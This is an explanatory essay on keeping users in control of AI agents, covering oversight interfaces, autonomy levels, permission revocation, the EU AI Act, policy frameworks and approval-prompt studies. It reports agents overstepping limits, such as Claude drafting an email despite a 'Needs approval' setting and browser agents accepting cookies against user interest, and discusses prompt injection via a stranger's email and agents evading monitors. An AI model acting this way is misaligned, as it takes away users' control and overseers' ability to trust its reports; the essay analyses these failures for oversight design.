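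### Six patterns and their weaknesses

Many agents show their reasoning, plans and actions as a sequence of steps, and some let the user edit the plan before work begins. A user who follows the steps can spot an unsafe one and intervene. The designer has to choose how much detail to show, because users can miss an unsafe step if the summary omits it or is too long to read closely. The displayed reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the action.

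A second pattern lets the user interrupt the agent or take over from it. In Operator, the user could take control of the agent's browser, while Cocoa, a research tool for scientists, has a switch that assigns each step to the agent or the user. Stopping the agent may not stop actions already under way. If the user presses "stop" a second after the agent has sent a hotel a booking request, the agent halts, but the hotel may still complete the booking. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with withdrawing permissions, which prevents a retry but leaves the outcome of the original request unresolved. It recommends basing recovery on whatever features a service offers for cancelling requests, preventing duplicates and reporting outcomes. A reliable stop button therefore depends partly on the hotel's system, which a rule about the agent's interface wouldn't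 cover.

In watch mode, an agent that reaches a sensitive site, such as a bank or an email account, requires the user's direct supervision and collects less information. Operator normally took regular screenshots as it worked but paused them in this mode. *PrivWeb* (2025) points out that screenshots can capture other people's information as well as the user's. The software has to recognise sensitive pages reliably, but if watch mode triggers too often, the interruptions reduce the work the agent saves the user. Feng and colleagues compare the mode to Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but can't ensure that they pay attention.

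Users can also write their own rules, such as "always ask before paying", which override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. But a rule may be too vague to apply, or a malicious rule may switch off a safeguard. There are also clear rules that the software can't enforce. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents, but leaves for future work a permission to check out only when the total is below $200. The system's permissions also last until somebody removes them.

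Some agents let users inspect and edit their memory, which often includes guesses about the user. An assistant might infer from one cheap trip that its user likes non-refundable rooms, and the user should be able to delete that guess. Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit how many clicks it takes to reach the memory page, so that developers can't hide it deep in a settings menu.

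But an edit on the screen may not change what the agent acts on. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five major memory systems by marking stored facts as revoked without deleting them. None of the five withheld revoked facts in every case. Ordinary searches returned revoked policies, which led agents to take unsafe actions even when the prompt explicitly prohibited them. Changing a single retrieval setting switched one system between safe and unsafe behaviour. The paper also presents a guard that sits between the agent and its memory and withholds facts it can identify as revoked or as contradicting their replacements. These findings support the argument for regulating the screen, provided that the regulator tests the agent's later behaviour, because systems that kept using the old fact would have met a rule that only required an "edit" button.

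The last pattern concerns agents with low-level control of a computer, such as access to its command line. The interface shows that the agent is working in a sandbox and reports the sandbox's condition, such as its age and any sign that activity has leaked out. Many systems display the sandbox, but few report its condition. Feng and colleagues would regulate this pattern first because developers have little commercial reason to adopt it voluntarily. It is also the hardest of the six to turn into a rule, because nobody has settled which measurements indicate a failing sandbox, and a poor measurement could lead the user to believe that a broken sandbox is sound.

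### Five levels of autonomy

The six patterns can leave a user with very different amounts of control, depending on how often the agent involves the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. Its "operator" is a user who directs the work, not the company that runs the agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user controls | In the hotel example |
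|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The whole plan, with the agent helping on request | The user chooses a hotel and asks for a summary of its reviews |
| 2 | Collaborator | A shared plan, which the user can edit, and any task the user takes over | The user compares rooms while the assistant checks dates |
| 3 | Consultant | Feedback and preferences, often without a way to take over directly | The assistant plans the search and asks which area the user prefers |
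| 4 | Approver | Credentials, obstacles the agent can't resolve, and consequential actions | The assistant chooses a room and asks for approval to pay |
| 5 | Observer | An emergency off-switch | The assistant books a room and the user reads the log |

The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. A developer can therefore reduce risk either by removing tools or by involving the user more often.

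The scale was quickly adopted for risk assessment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to decide how rigorous a company's controls should be, and traces it through earlier automation scales to a ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists it beside rival scales that measure autonomy by the agent's role or by its performance on tasks.

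Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, along with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment would require renewal, because it could change when the agent involves its user.

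The proposed autonomy test runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a required success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds, and the least help it needed determines its level. This fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent designed to ask permission before every payment might complete all the tasks alone if none involved a payment, and a weak agent designed to run unsupervised might need constant help. To certify how an agent was designed to behave, a tester would also need to check whether it stops and asks when it should.

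A lower level of autonomy doesn't always mean less risk. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn revenue on its own and a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. If the user will readily approve, the two are about equally risky. In their paper, a user can also be another AI, so an agent can be at level 4 while no person approves anything. A regulator who wants people in charge would have to require a human approver who gives the approvals some thought.

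### Permissions that users can't take back

For a user to stay in charge, the permissions on the screen need to match those the agent has. Zhang and Wang surveyed 18 web agents in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. According to Michael and Roesner, Zhang and Wang found widespread problems, including permissions that were too coarse and options for withdrawing them that were deceptive or missing. They also found a gap between the permission a user selected and the broader one that took effect. For example, a user might think they had approved one booking when the agent had gained lasting access to the account.

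Michael and Roesner found similar problems when they tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users who had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder could not withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were changing the computer's own settings, where available, and uninstalling the app.

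The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent freely opened Gmail there. A year earlier, Feng and colleagues had used examples from the same product to illustrate takeover and watch mode. Takeover is useful to someone who is watching the agent, but it doesn't replace a rule that applies when nobody is watching.

Research prototypes are often worse than commercial products at letting users withdraw permissions. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only a few recent works deal with permissions directly. Those works offer ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no way to revoke them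 while the agent runs or to make them expire. An agent can therefore keep a permission long after the user's reason for granting it has gone.

### Displays that give false reassurance

One objection to regulating interfaces is that a display can make users feel in control when they aren't. Michael and Roesner found an example in Claude's chatbot, which offered three settings for each permission, "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log showed the tool call marked as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. An email draft does little harm, but a user who relies on that label would expect to be asked about more serious actions too.

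Feng and colleagues want policymakers to work with national AI safety institutes and outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, on tests of whether a required control exists and behaves as expected. Such tests seem feasible, since two researchers found the discrepancy in the Claude case with an ordinary browser. But a single test before release wouldn't be enough because operators can change a hosted agent at any time, so regulators would need something like the renewal rule for autonomy certificates.

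The objection about written reasoning is harder to answer. Feng and colleagues accept that showing an agent's written reasoning helps only if it is faithful to the agent's actual process. They cite one paper reporting that what reasoning models write doesn't always match their actual reasoning, but another reporting that models have difficulty evading a monitor when a task is hard enough that they have to write out their reasoning.

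A list of actions doesn't have this problem, because ordinary software executes each tool call and can record it regardless of what the model writes about its motives. In the Claude case, the log showed that no approval had been required, but the only evidence for the explanation was the model's own account. A rule could therefore require a complete and accurate record of actions, and treat the displayed reasoning as a useful but unreliable addition.

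### Unsubscribe links, accessibility rules and cookie banners

Feng and colleagues support their proposal with three kinds of existing interface law: unsubscribe rules for marketing email, accessibility rules for people with visual or motor impairments, and privacy laws that led to consent banners and opt-out controls. These laws differ in how much they rely on the user's attention.

Unsubscribe rules are the most encouraging example. Feng and colleagues describe them as requiring a one-click button, but the US CAN-SPAM Act lets a sender ask the recipient to send a reply or visit a single web page instead, and gives the sender ten business days to comply. The rule still affects the system behind the screen, because the sender has to keep a working list of people it may no longer email. Anyone can check compliance by unsubscribing and seeing whether the messages stop. An accessibility rule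 can be tested in a similar way, since an inspector can check whether a blind person can complete a purchase with a screen reader.

Cookie banners worked much less well. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a high standard for valid consent, but companies that profit from tracking designed the consent screens. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020), which Feng and colleagues cite, examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular UK websites. Only 11.8% met a minimal set of conditions based on European law, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants, but the result suggests that many recorded choices reflected the banner's design more than users' views about tracking.

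Regulators have punished companies for some dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. In January 2022, more than three years after the GDPR took effect, the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. The authority could prove the violation by counting clicks. It would be harder to prove that the wording of an agent's requests nudged people towards "yes". Feng and colleagues conclude from dark-patterns regulation that technical, policy and design experts should write rules together and test their effects on real users in case a rule backfires.

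By this comparison, a stop button or a memory editor resembles an unsubscribe link, because an inspector can test it without guessing what the user was thinking. Watch mode and visible reasoning are closer to a cookie banner. Their value depends on the user reading and thinking, and a company can follow the wording of a rule while making it unlikely that the user will do either.

Agents also weaken existing interface laws, because the person the law protects may never see the screen. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied browsing agents on mock websites with consent dialogs. The title refers to consent that an agent gives on a user's behalf without a meaningful chance for the user to notice or intervene. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated eight popular agents and warned that flaws in them could cause enormous privacy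 harm.

In cookie tests reported in Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*, four of eight agents chose "accept all" at least once, even when "deny all" was equally easy to reach. One used an extension that dismissed banners by accepting them. Another accepted cookies when the banner blocked the page, which helped it finish the task but reduced the user's privacy. A third asked the user. Making the two buttons equally prominent corrects a bias in people's choices, but it doesn't stop an agent from accepting cookies to get to the next page. A rule for the agent's own interface could require the agent to ask for the user's preference once and apply it everywhere.

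### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU has already put part of this approach into law, although the relevant duties don't yet apply. Under the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

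- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure

The words "in a safe state" partly address the problem of the half-finished booking, because a system that merely freezes might not comply. The article requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a more independent agent needs stronger measures. It doesn't specify a screen layout or require editable memory or a display of the sandbox's condition. Guidance provides some of the detail. For example, the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA covers the human-machine interface in its guideline on oversight.

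These duties cover only high-risk systems. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as one, because the Act lists employment as a high-risk area, but an assistant that books hotels normally would not. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person to the process does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

The standard may be difficult for agents to meet. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could teach an agent to evade oversight. It concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. On this view, even a well-designed stop button would not make such an agent lawful, because its overseers couldn't know when to press it.

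The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety laws. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Most systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must make them comply by 2 August 2030.

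## Why some hold that identity and permissions are not enough

In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) argue that authentication and authorization leave a gap. In an example like theirs, a shop lets its customer-service agent issue refunds up to a set amount. A customer asks for a refund below the limit, the agent presents a valid token, and the payment system sends the money, even though the shop's rules say a manager should have reviewed the case first. The payment system can verify which agent is asking and that the agent may issue refunds of this size, but it can't verify whether this refund needs a manager's review or the customer's consent, or whether the shop has suspended refunds for the season.

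Let R(a) be the site's check on an action a, and let I be the set of actions that the agent's owner would want. The failure occurs when

R(a) = valid and a ∉ I.

The non-refundable $590 booking from the earlier example meets both conditions, because the assistant's token allows it and the user wouldn't want it.

Better identification can't close this gap on its own. Another traveller might have wanted that room and told the same assistant to book it. The hotel would receive the same kind of request, from the same operator, with the same kind of token. A check based only on the agent's identity, its permissions and the request must treat both bookings the same way. This supports Reyzelman's view that intent matters more than identity. But a hotel can't observe intent, so it needs some evidence of what the user wanted or some other reason to trust the request.

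Defenders of identity and permissions reply that many of these failures come from poorly designed permissions. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a company that gives a purchasing agent an existing account with broad powers. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has bought items outside company policy, awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Bradshaw blames the agent's setup. The company named no sponsor for it, issued credentials that lasted too long and set permissions that did not distinguish between kinds of purchase. Bradshaw's remedy is to give the agent a named sponsor, a bounded mandate, narrower permissions and a declared level of autonomy, and to keep a usable record of what happened.

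Narrower permissions would have protected the bank details, since an agent that raises orders has no need to edit them. The outdated prices are harder to prevent, because renewing contracts may be part of the agent's job. In InfoQ's podcast episode *Securing AI Agents*, Sahil Agarwal proposes building more of the circumstances into the permission itself. Agarwal's DPACT framework (delegation, policy, auditability, context and time) replaces simple token-based access with bounded, delegated authority. Critics of the present systems want to go further, but they disagree about where the missing information should come from.

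### Requiring proof at the point of action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) bases its proposal on how institutions control people with dangerous powers. Before a doctor in the US can prescribe a controlled drug, separate authorities must confirm the patient's record, the absence of a dangerous drug interaction, and the doctor's registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning. The paper would treat AI agents the same way for a short list of consequential, irreversible actions. An agent could plan freely but would have no power to carry out those actions itself.

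The process has four steps:

1. The agent asks a central service, called the hub, to authorise a specific action. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the facts that need proof.
2. The agent contacts an outside system for each fact. If the fact holds, that system signs a statement containing the fact, the identifier and an expiry time. Salfeld-Nebgen calls such a statement an attestation.
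3. The agent takes the attestations to the hub. The hub checks that they are all present, genuine, unexpired and tied to this request, and then applies a fixed policy to the facts.
4. If the policy permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a token for that action alone. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals any later alteration.

The agent can't forge an attestation because it doesn't have the outside systems' signing keys. It also can't reuse one patient's interaction check for another, because the signature covers the identifier of the original request. The hub's own receipts can serve as evidence later. In the prescribing example, if the patient has transferred from elsewhere, the policy requires a receipt showing that the release of their medical records went through the same process.

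Policy checks on tool calls usually lack this kind of evidence. A check might have a drug's name and dose, but no record of whether anyone has looked for interactions with the patient's other medicines. Better training doesn't solve this problem, since a model can't infer from its prompt whether a licence is still valid.

For the hotel booking, the operator could require proof before the assistant pays. The booking site would attest to the price and cancellation terms, and the conference organiser to the dates and venue. If the policy requires a refundable room, the hub would refuse the $590 booking even if the stranger's email has convinced the assistant that the room is refundable. The operator could also require the booking site to attest that the hotel needs a passport scan before the assistant sends one.

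But if the policy doesn't mention refunds, the fraudulent booking goes through with perfect evidence. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the hub doesn't check whether the declared action matches the user's goal. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that each pass. Human institutions have the same weakness. For example, a doctor can meet every formal requirement and still write a prescription for an illegitimate purpose.

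An attestation also proves only that a system signed a statement, not that the statement is true. The "partner hotel" would be an unreliable source on its own cancellation terms. Even an accurate attestation can become outdated before the agent acts, for example if an authority revokes a licence. Short expiry times reduce this risk but do not remove it.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but no measurements of its security, speed or cost. Collecting several signed statements takes time and engineering effort, and Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that this may be too much for routine operations, which many people would say include booking a hotel.

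A defender of permissions can fairly describe this design as authorization with better information. The prototype's policies are written for Cedar, an existing authorization language, and the hub can issue a narrow token much like those OAuth already supports. Salfeld-Nebgen describes the components as well established. Combining them will be easiest where outside systems already produce the facts the policies require. In the paper's software example, an agent may release new code only if automated tests pass and cover at least 80% of it, two people have approved it, no review comments remain unresolved, and a scan finds no serious vulnerabilities. Software companies often have systems that record these facts, but a small hotel or conference organiser probably has no system that could sign a statement for a stranger's agent.

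### Adding rules about behaviour

Kaul and colleagues propose writing the owner's expectations as rules that software checks just before each action. Their framework, AgentBound, runs after ordinary authorization and combines the verdicts of three authorities. The first is the delegated permission in the agent's token. The second is a "behavioural constitution", a signed set of rules in which the owner specifies, for example, when the agent must ask for approval. The third is a "site action contract", which describes what an action does on a particular site, including whether it can be reversed.

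Each authority returns permit, review or deny. With these ordered from least to most strict, the result is

final verdict = max(permission, constitution, site contract).

The strictest verdict therefore wins, and any conditions that the authorities impose add up. A person's approval can satisfy a demand for review, but it can't authorise an action that the token forbids. For the $590 room, the three authorities might reach these verdicts:

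| Authority | Relevant content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated permission | Book rooms costing up to $600 | Permit |
| Behavioural constitution | Ask the user before any purchase that can't be reversed | Review |
| Site action contract | This rate is non-refundable; the site itself requires no review | Permit |

The final verdict is review, so the assistant has to ask the user. The site contract supplies the cancellation terms that the user's rule depends on, so the assistant doesn't have to notice them itself. The same arrangement would handle the refund, because the shop's constitution could send certain refunds to a manager even when the amount is within the agent's limit.

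After each decision, the agent and the AgentBound service both sign a receipt. The receipt records the action, the token, the exact versions of the constitution and site contract, and each authority's verdict. An auditor with those documents can later repeat the calculation and confirm that the rules led to the recorded decision. An ordinary log usually shows what an agent did but not which rules allowed it.

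AgentBound also covers agents that run repeatedly while nobody is present. The owner signs a long-lived "standing delegation" that can't be used to act directly. Before each run, the system uses it to create a short-lived credential tied to the latest version of the constitution. For example, if the travel assistant checks hotel prices every night and the user adds a rule one afternoon against non-refundable rooms, the rule will apply that night without a new authorization.

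Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported test results, but they have designed a benchmark that would measure how often the system reaches the correct verdict and what share of forbidden actions gets through. It would compare the full system with authorization alone and with each additional authority, which should show how much the new rules contribute. Each scenario comes with a constitution and a correct answer that follows from it, so the benchmark can show whether the software applies its rules correctly but not whether a busy user would have written the right ones.

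The framework does not detect prompt injection, which Kaul and colleagues place outside its scope. It can still stop an action that an injected instruction causes if a rule covers that action. Rules about the model's confidence look particularly weak against injection. If the agent reports its own confidence, text that fools the agent may also make it report high confidence.

Defenders of permissions see a behavioural constitution as simply another policy. AgentBound can enforce what the constitution permits, but the owner cares about what they would want the agent to do. AgentBound still allows unwanted actions that the constitution permits, and it unnecessarily refuses or requests approval for useful actions that the constitution doesn't permit. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the framework depends on the quality of its constitutions and site contracts. They also overstate the limits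 of authorization by treating approval chains as something it can't express, since Salfeld-Nebgen's Cedar policy for releasing software requires two approvals.

Even so, AgentBound provides a standard place for a customer's rule about irreversible purchases and for a site's statement about which purchases are irreversible. An ordinary token's OAuth scopes have no obvious place for either. But users would still have to think of the rules, and sites would have to describe their actions honestly.

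### Relying on the model's judgement

No one can write a rule for every situation, so AI companies also train models to act sensibly when their instructions don't cover a case. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and that they should do so while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

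Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Instructions still follow a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. New guidance explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want.

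According to the passages of the Spec quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), this kind of judgement can fail in two ways. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. OpenAI's solution is for the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked and then let the user decide.

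Under the Spec, the model should also not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. It should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. Mowshowitz reports that the general principle of controlling side effects has moved from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the user level. The practical difference may be small, but a user's permission is a weak safeguard when the side effect falls on another person, as it did in the gym booking.

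Anthropic puts more weight on judgement. It published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles in new situations "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic uses this constitution to help train the models, whereas AgentBound's constitutions are rules that outside software enforces.

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, compare the model to an experienced professional whose employer trusts them to use judgement instead of following a checklist. They also want to avoid narrow rules because they think training a model on even a small behaviour can change its wider character. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn that protecting itself matters more than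 meeting people's needs.

In the hotel example, a model with good judgement would recognise that the instructions came from a stranger's email and ignore them. It would see no reason to send anyone a passport, and it would check with the user before spending $590 on a non-refundable room. No one would need to write a rule about passports, and the assistant could keep its ability to send email. Judgement might even help with a misleading hotel listing, which permissions alone do little to guard against.

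The evidence that models can do this reliably is thin. OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to teach the Spec's values and will report the results later, but it admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Askell and Carlsmith admit something similar about Claude. Anthropic's *Alignment* research page lists a report from 9 October 2026 with examples of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how often better judgement prevents a harmful action that an agent's permissions would have allowed. The tests described earlier measured only how well models resist prompt injection, which is one kind of failure.

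Askell and Carlsmith themselves make a good case for outside rules. They write that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. They think rules make the most sense when mistakes would be serious, when a model's judgement may not be robust, or when flexibility would give someone a reason to exploit it. Payments and identity documents seem to meet at least the first and last of these conditions. Permissions also protect people who can't inspect the model, such as a hotel that can verify a $600 limit in a signed token but not the judgement of a stranger's assistant.

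Anthropic and OpenAI don't present judgement as a replacement for human control. The Claude constitution prioritises not undermining human oversight over the model's other ethical principles, because training may have left the model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A model trained this way should accept a permission it disagrees with. If the training fails, an enforced permission still limits what the model can do.

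### Registering agents in law

It may be unclear who is legally responsible for an agent's actions even when the agent has good judgement and well-drawn permissions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this the "legal attribution gap". They argue that current protocols can show that an agent exists and that someone gave it technical access, but not who bears legal responsibility for it, whether the person who granted its authority had the right to do so, or who owns the data and other value it produces. A company's rules for its own agents don't answer these questions for anyone outside the company.

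Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent register would list AI systems as legal objects. Much like a registered car, an agent would be tied to one or more identified people or companies, without becoming a legal person itself.

Each registered agent would have a "smart legal instrument", a legal document cryptographically attached to the agent's entry, with terms that software can evaluate when the agent acts. The instrument can include a clause that brings in the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force when the agent acts, so a change in the law could affect the agent's next action without anyone rewriting the instrument. Revocation would be a "legal kill switch" that ends the agent's authority. The proposal also discusses making registration a condition of taking part in the economy, and advises organisations to admit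 only registered agents.

In the hotel example, the register would link the travel assistant to its operator. The instrument might authorise the assistant to make contracts in the user's name for refundable rooms costing up to $600. The hotel's software would consult the register before accepting a booking, and the non-refundable room would fail the check. If the user discovered the malicious email and revoked the assistant's authority, every business that consulted the register would see the change. This could solve part of the revocation problem described earlier, but only for businesses that check the register.

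If the instrument did not mention refunds, the booking would go ahead, but the user and the hotel would at least know which company was responsible for the assistant. Blycha and colleagues consider this especially important if lawmakers adopt strict liability, which would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it causes even if they were not at fault. They argue that companies need a way to trace and limit that exposure before they can manage it or insure against it.

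AULA has no test results. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question, along with the protocol's specification, a formal threat model and a basis in legislation. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and fraudsters have little reason to register. They also warn that economies are likely to become unstable if governments don't adopt such measures quickly enough, but they have no data from a working system to support this prediction.

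Defenders of simpler identity systems can point out that courts already find someone responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A delegation credential that names both the user and the agent could give a court much of the evidence it needs, without a new register or legislation.

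Blycha and colleagues answer that courts work slowly and after the event, while agents act continuously and across company boundaries. The Air Canada case was also relatively simple, because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a booking passed through a travel assistant, a search agent and a payment agent from three companies. If a register is worthwhile anywhere, it will probably be in such disputes.

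## Do approval prompts and AI reviewers make good decisions?

Rules written in advance leave some actions undecided. In the hotel example, a sensible policy might neither allow nor forbid the non-refundable $590 room, so the decision has to wait until the assistant tries to book it. Many products then show the user an approval prompt. A growing number instead have a second model, called an AI reviewer, decide whether the action may go ahead. Critics doubt both methods, because a user may click "allow" without reading and a reviewer may misjudge what the user wanted.

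### What happened with phone permissions

In 2011, Android phones listed the permissions an app requested before the user installed it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether this worked. They surveyed 308 Android users through in-app advertisements. They also watched 25 people install apps in a coffee shop, without telling them the study was about security.

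In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of 24 people observed installing a coupon app, 4 (17%) looked at the permissions list, 10 knew about it but ignored it, and 10 didn't know it existed.

People also misunderstood the list. Felt and colleagues asked 302 of the survey respondents three multiple-choice questions each about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 people got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, but some of the errors were serious. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew what it did.

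Of the ten people who knew about Android's list of permission warnings but ignored it, three said they used to read it. Android showed these warnings for about 90% of apps, so the three may have had what researchers now call approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up.

The prompts still helped a minority. A fifth of the people in the coffee shop could describe an app they had decided not to install because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped this minority could protect everyone else through app reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read. Agent users can't protect each other this way, because a request to run one command on one person's computer is never shown to anyone else.

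### How people answer an agent's requests

A coding agent can ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon, while an Android user saw only one permission list per app. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

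Most of the requests are for safe commands, which an attentive user would also approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to say no when asked about the direction of the work.

Many users also choose to skip approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run some commands without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

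Anthropic then ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's AI reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

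Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 commands that auto mode had allowed.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than a developer would be with a live database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic, which sells the reviewer, doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused safe commands in the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

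Evidence from real use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

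People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer sent to them, and the reviewer let the rest through. A third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

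| | Approve every action | AI reviewer first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on permissions | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The AI reviewer in this study sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But a third or more in every group let it read private messages, which is harder to explain.

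The result for user-written rules weakens the case for having users settle decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rule-writing group and the AI-reviewer group was not statistically significant, but the difference from the group that approved everything was. All three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

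The two refusal rates, 60% and 13.6%, are far apart. Yan's participants read 18 requests in plain language, while Anthropic's testers read computer commands in sessions that could include more than 50 prompts. The number of requests, their wording or the kinds of action involved could explain the gap, and neither study separates their effects. Still, the comparison suggests that people can make useful decisions when requests are few and easy to understand.

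### Systems that ask less often

A sandbox can remove many approval prompts, because the agent needs no approval for actions that cannot reach anything outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The remaining requests, such as contacting an unfamiliar server, are the difficult ones, and someone still has to judge what the user would want.

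Michael and Roesner examined how permission systems get this information from users. They began with 30 papers and projects, discarded 9 that didn't fit, and classified the remaining 21 by three stages. Their categories run roughly from least to most user control.

| Stage | What it covers | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The form in which someone states the policy | None; ordinary language; security labels; fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never"; structured rules; any program the user writes |
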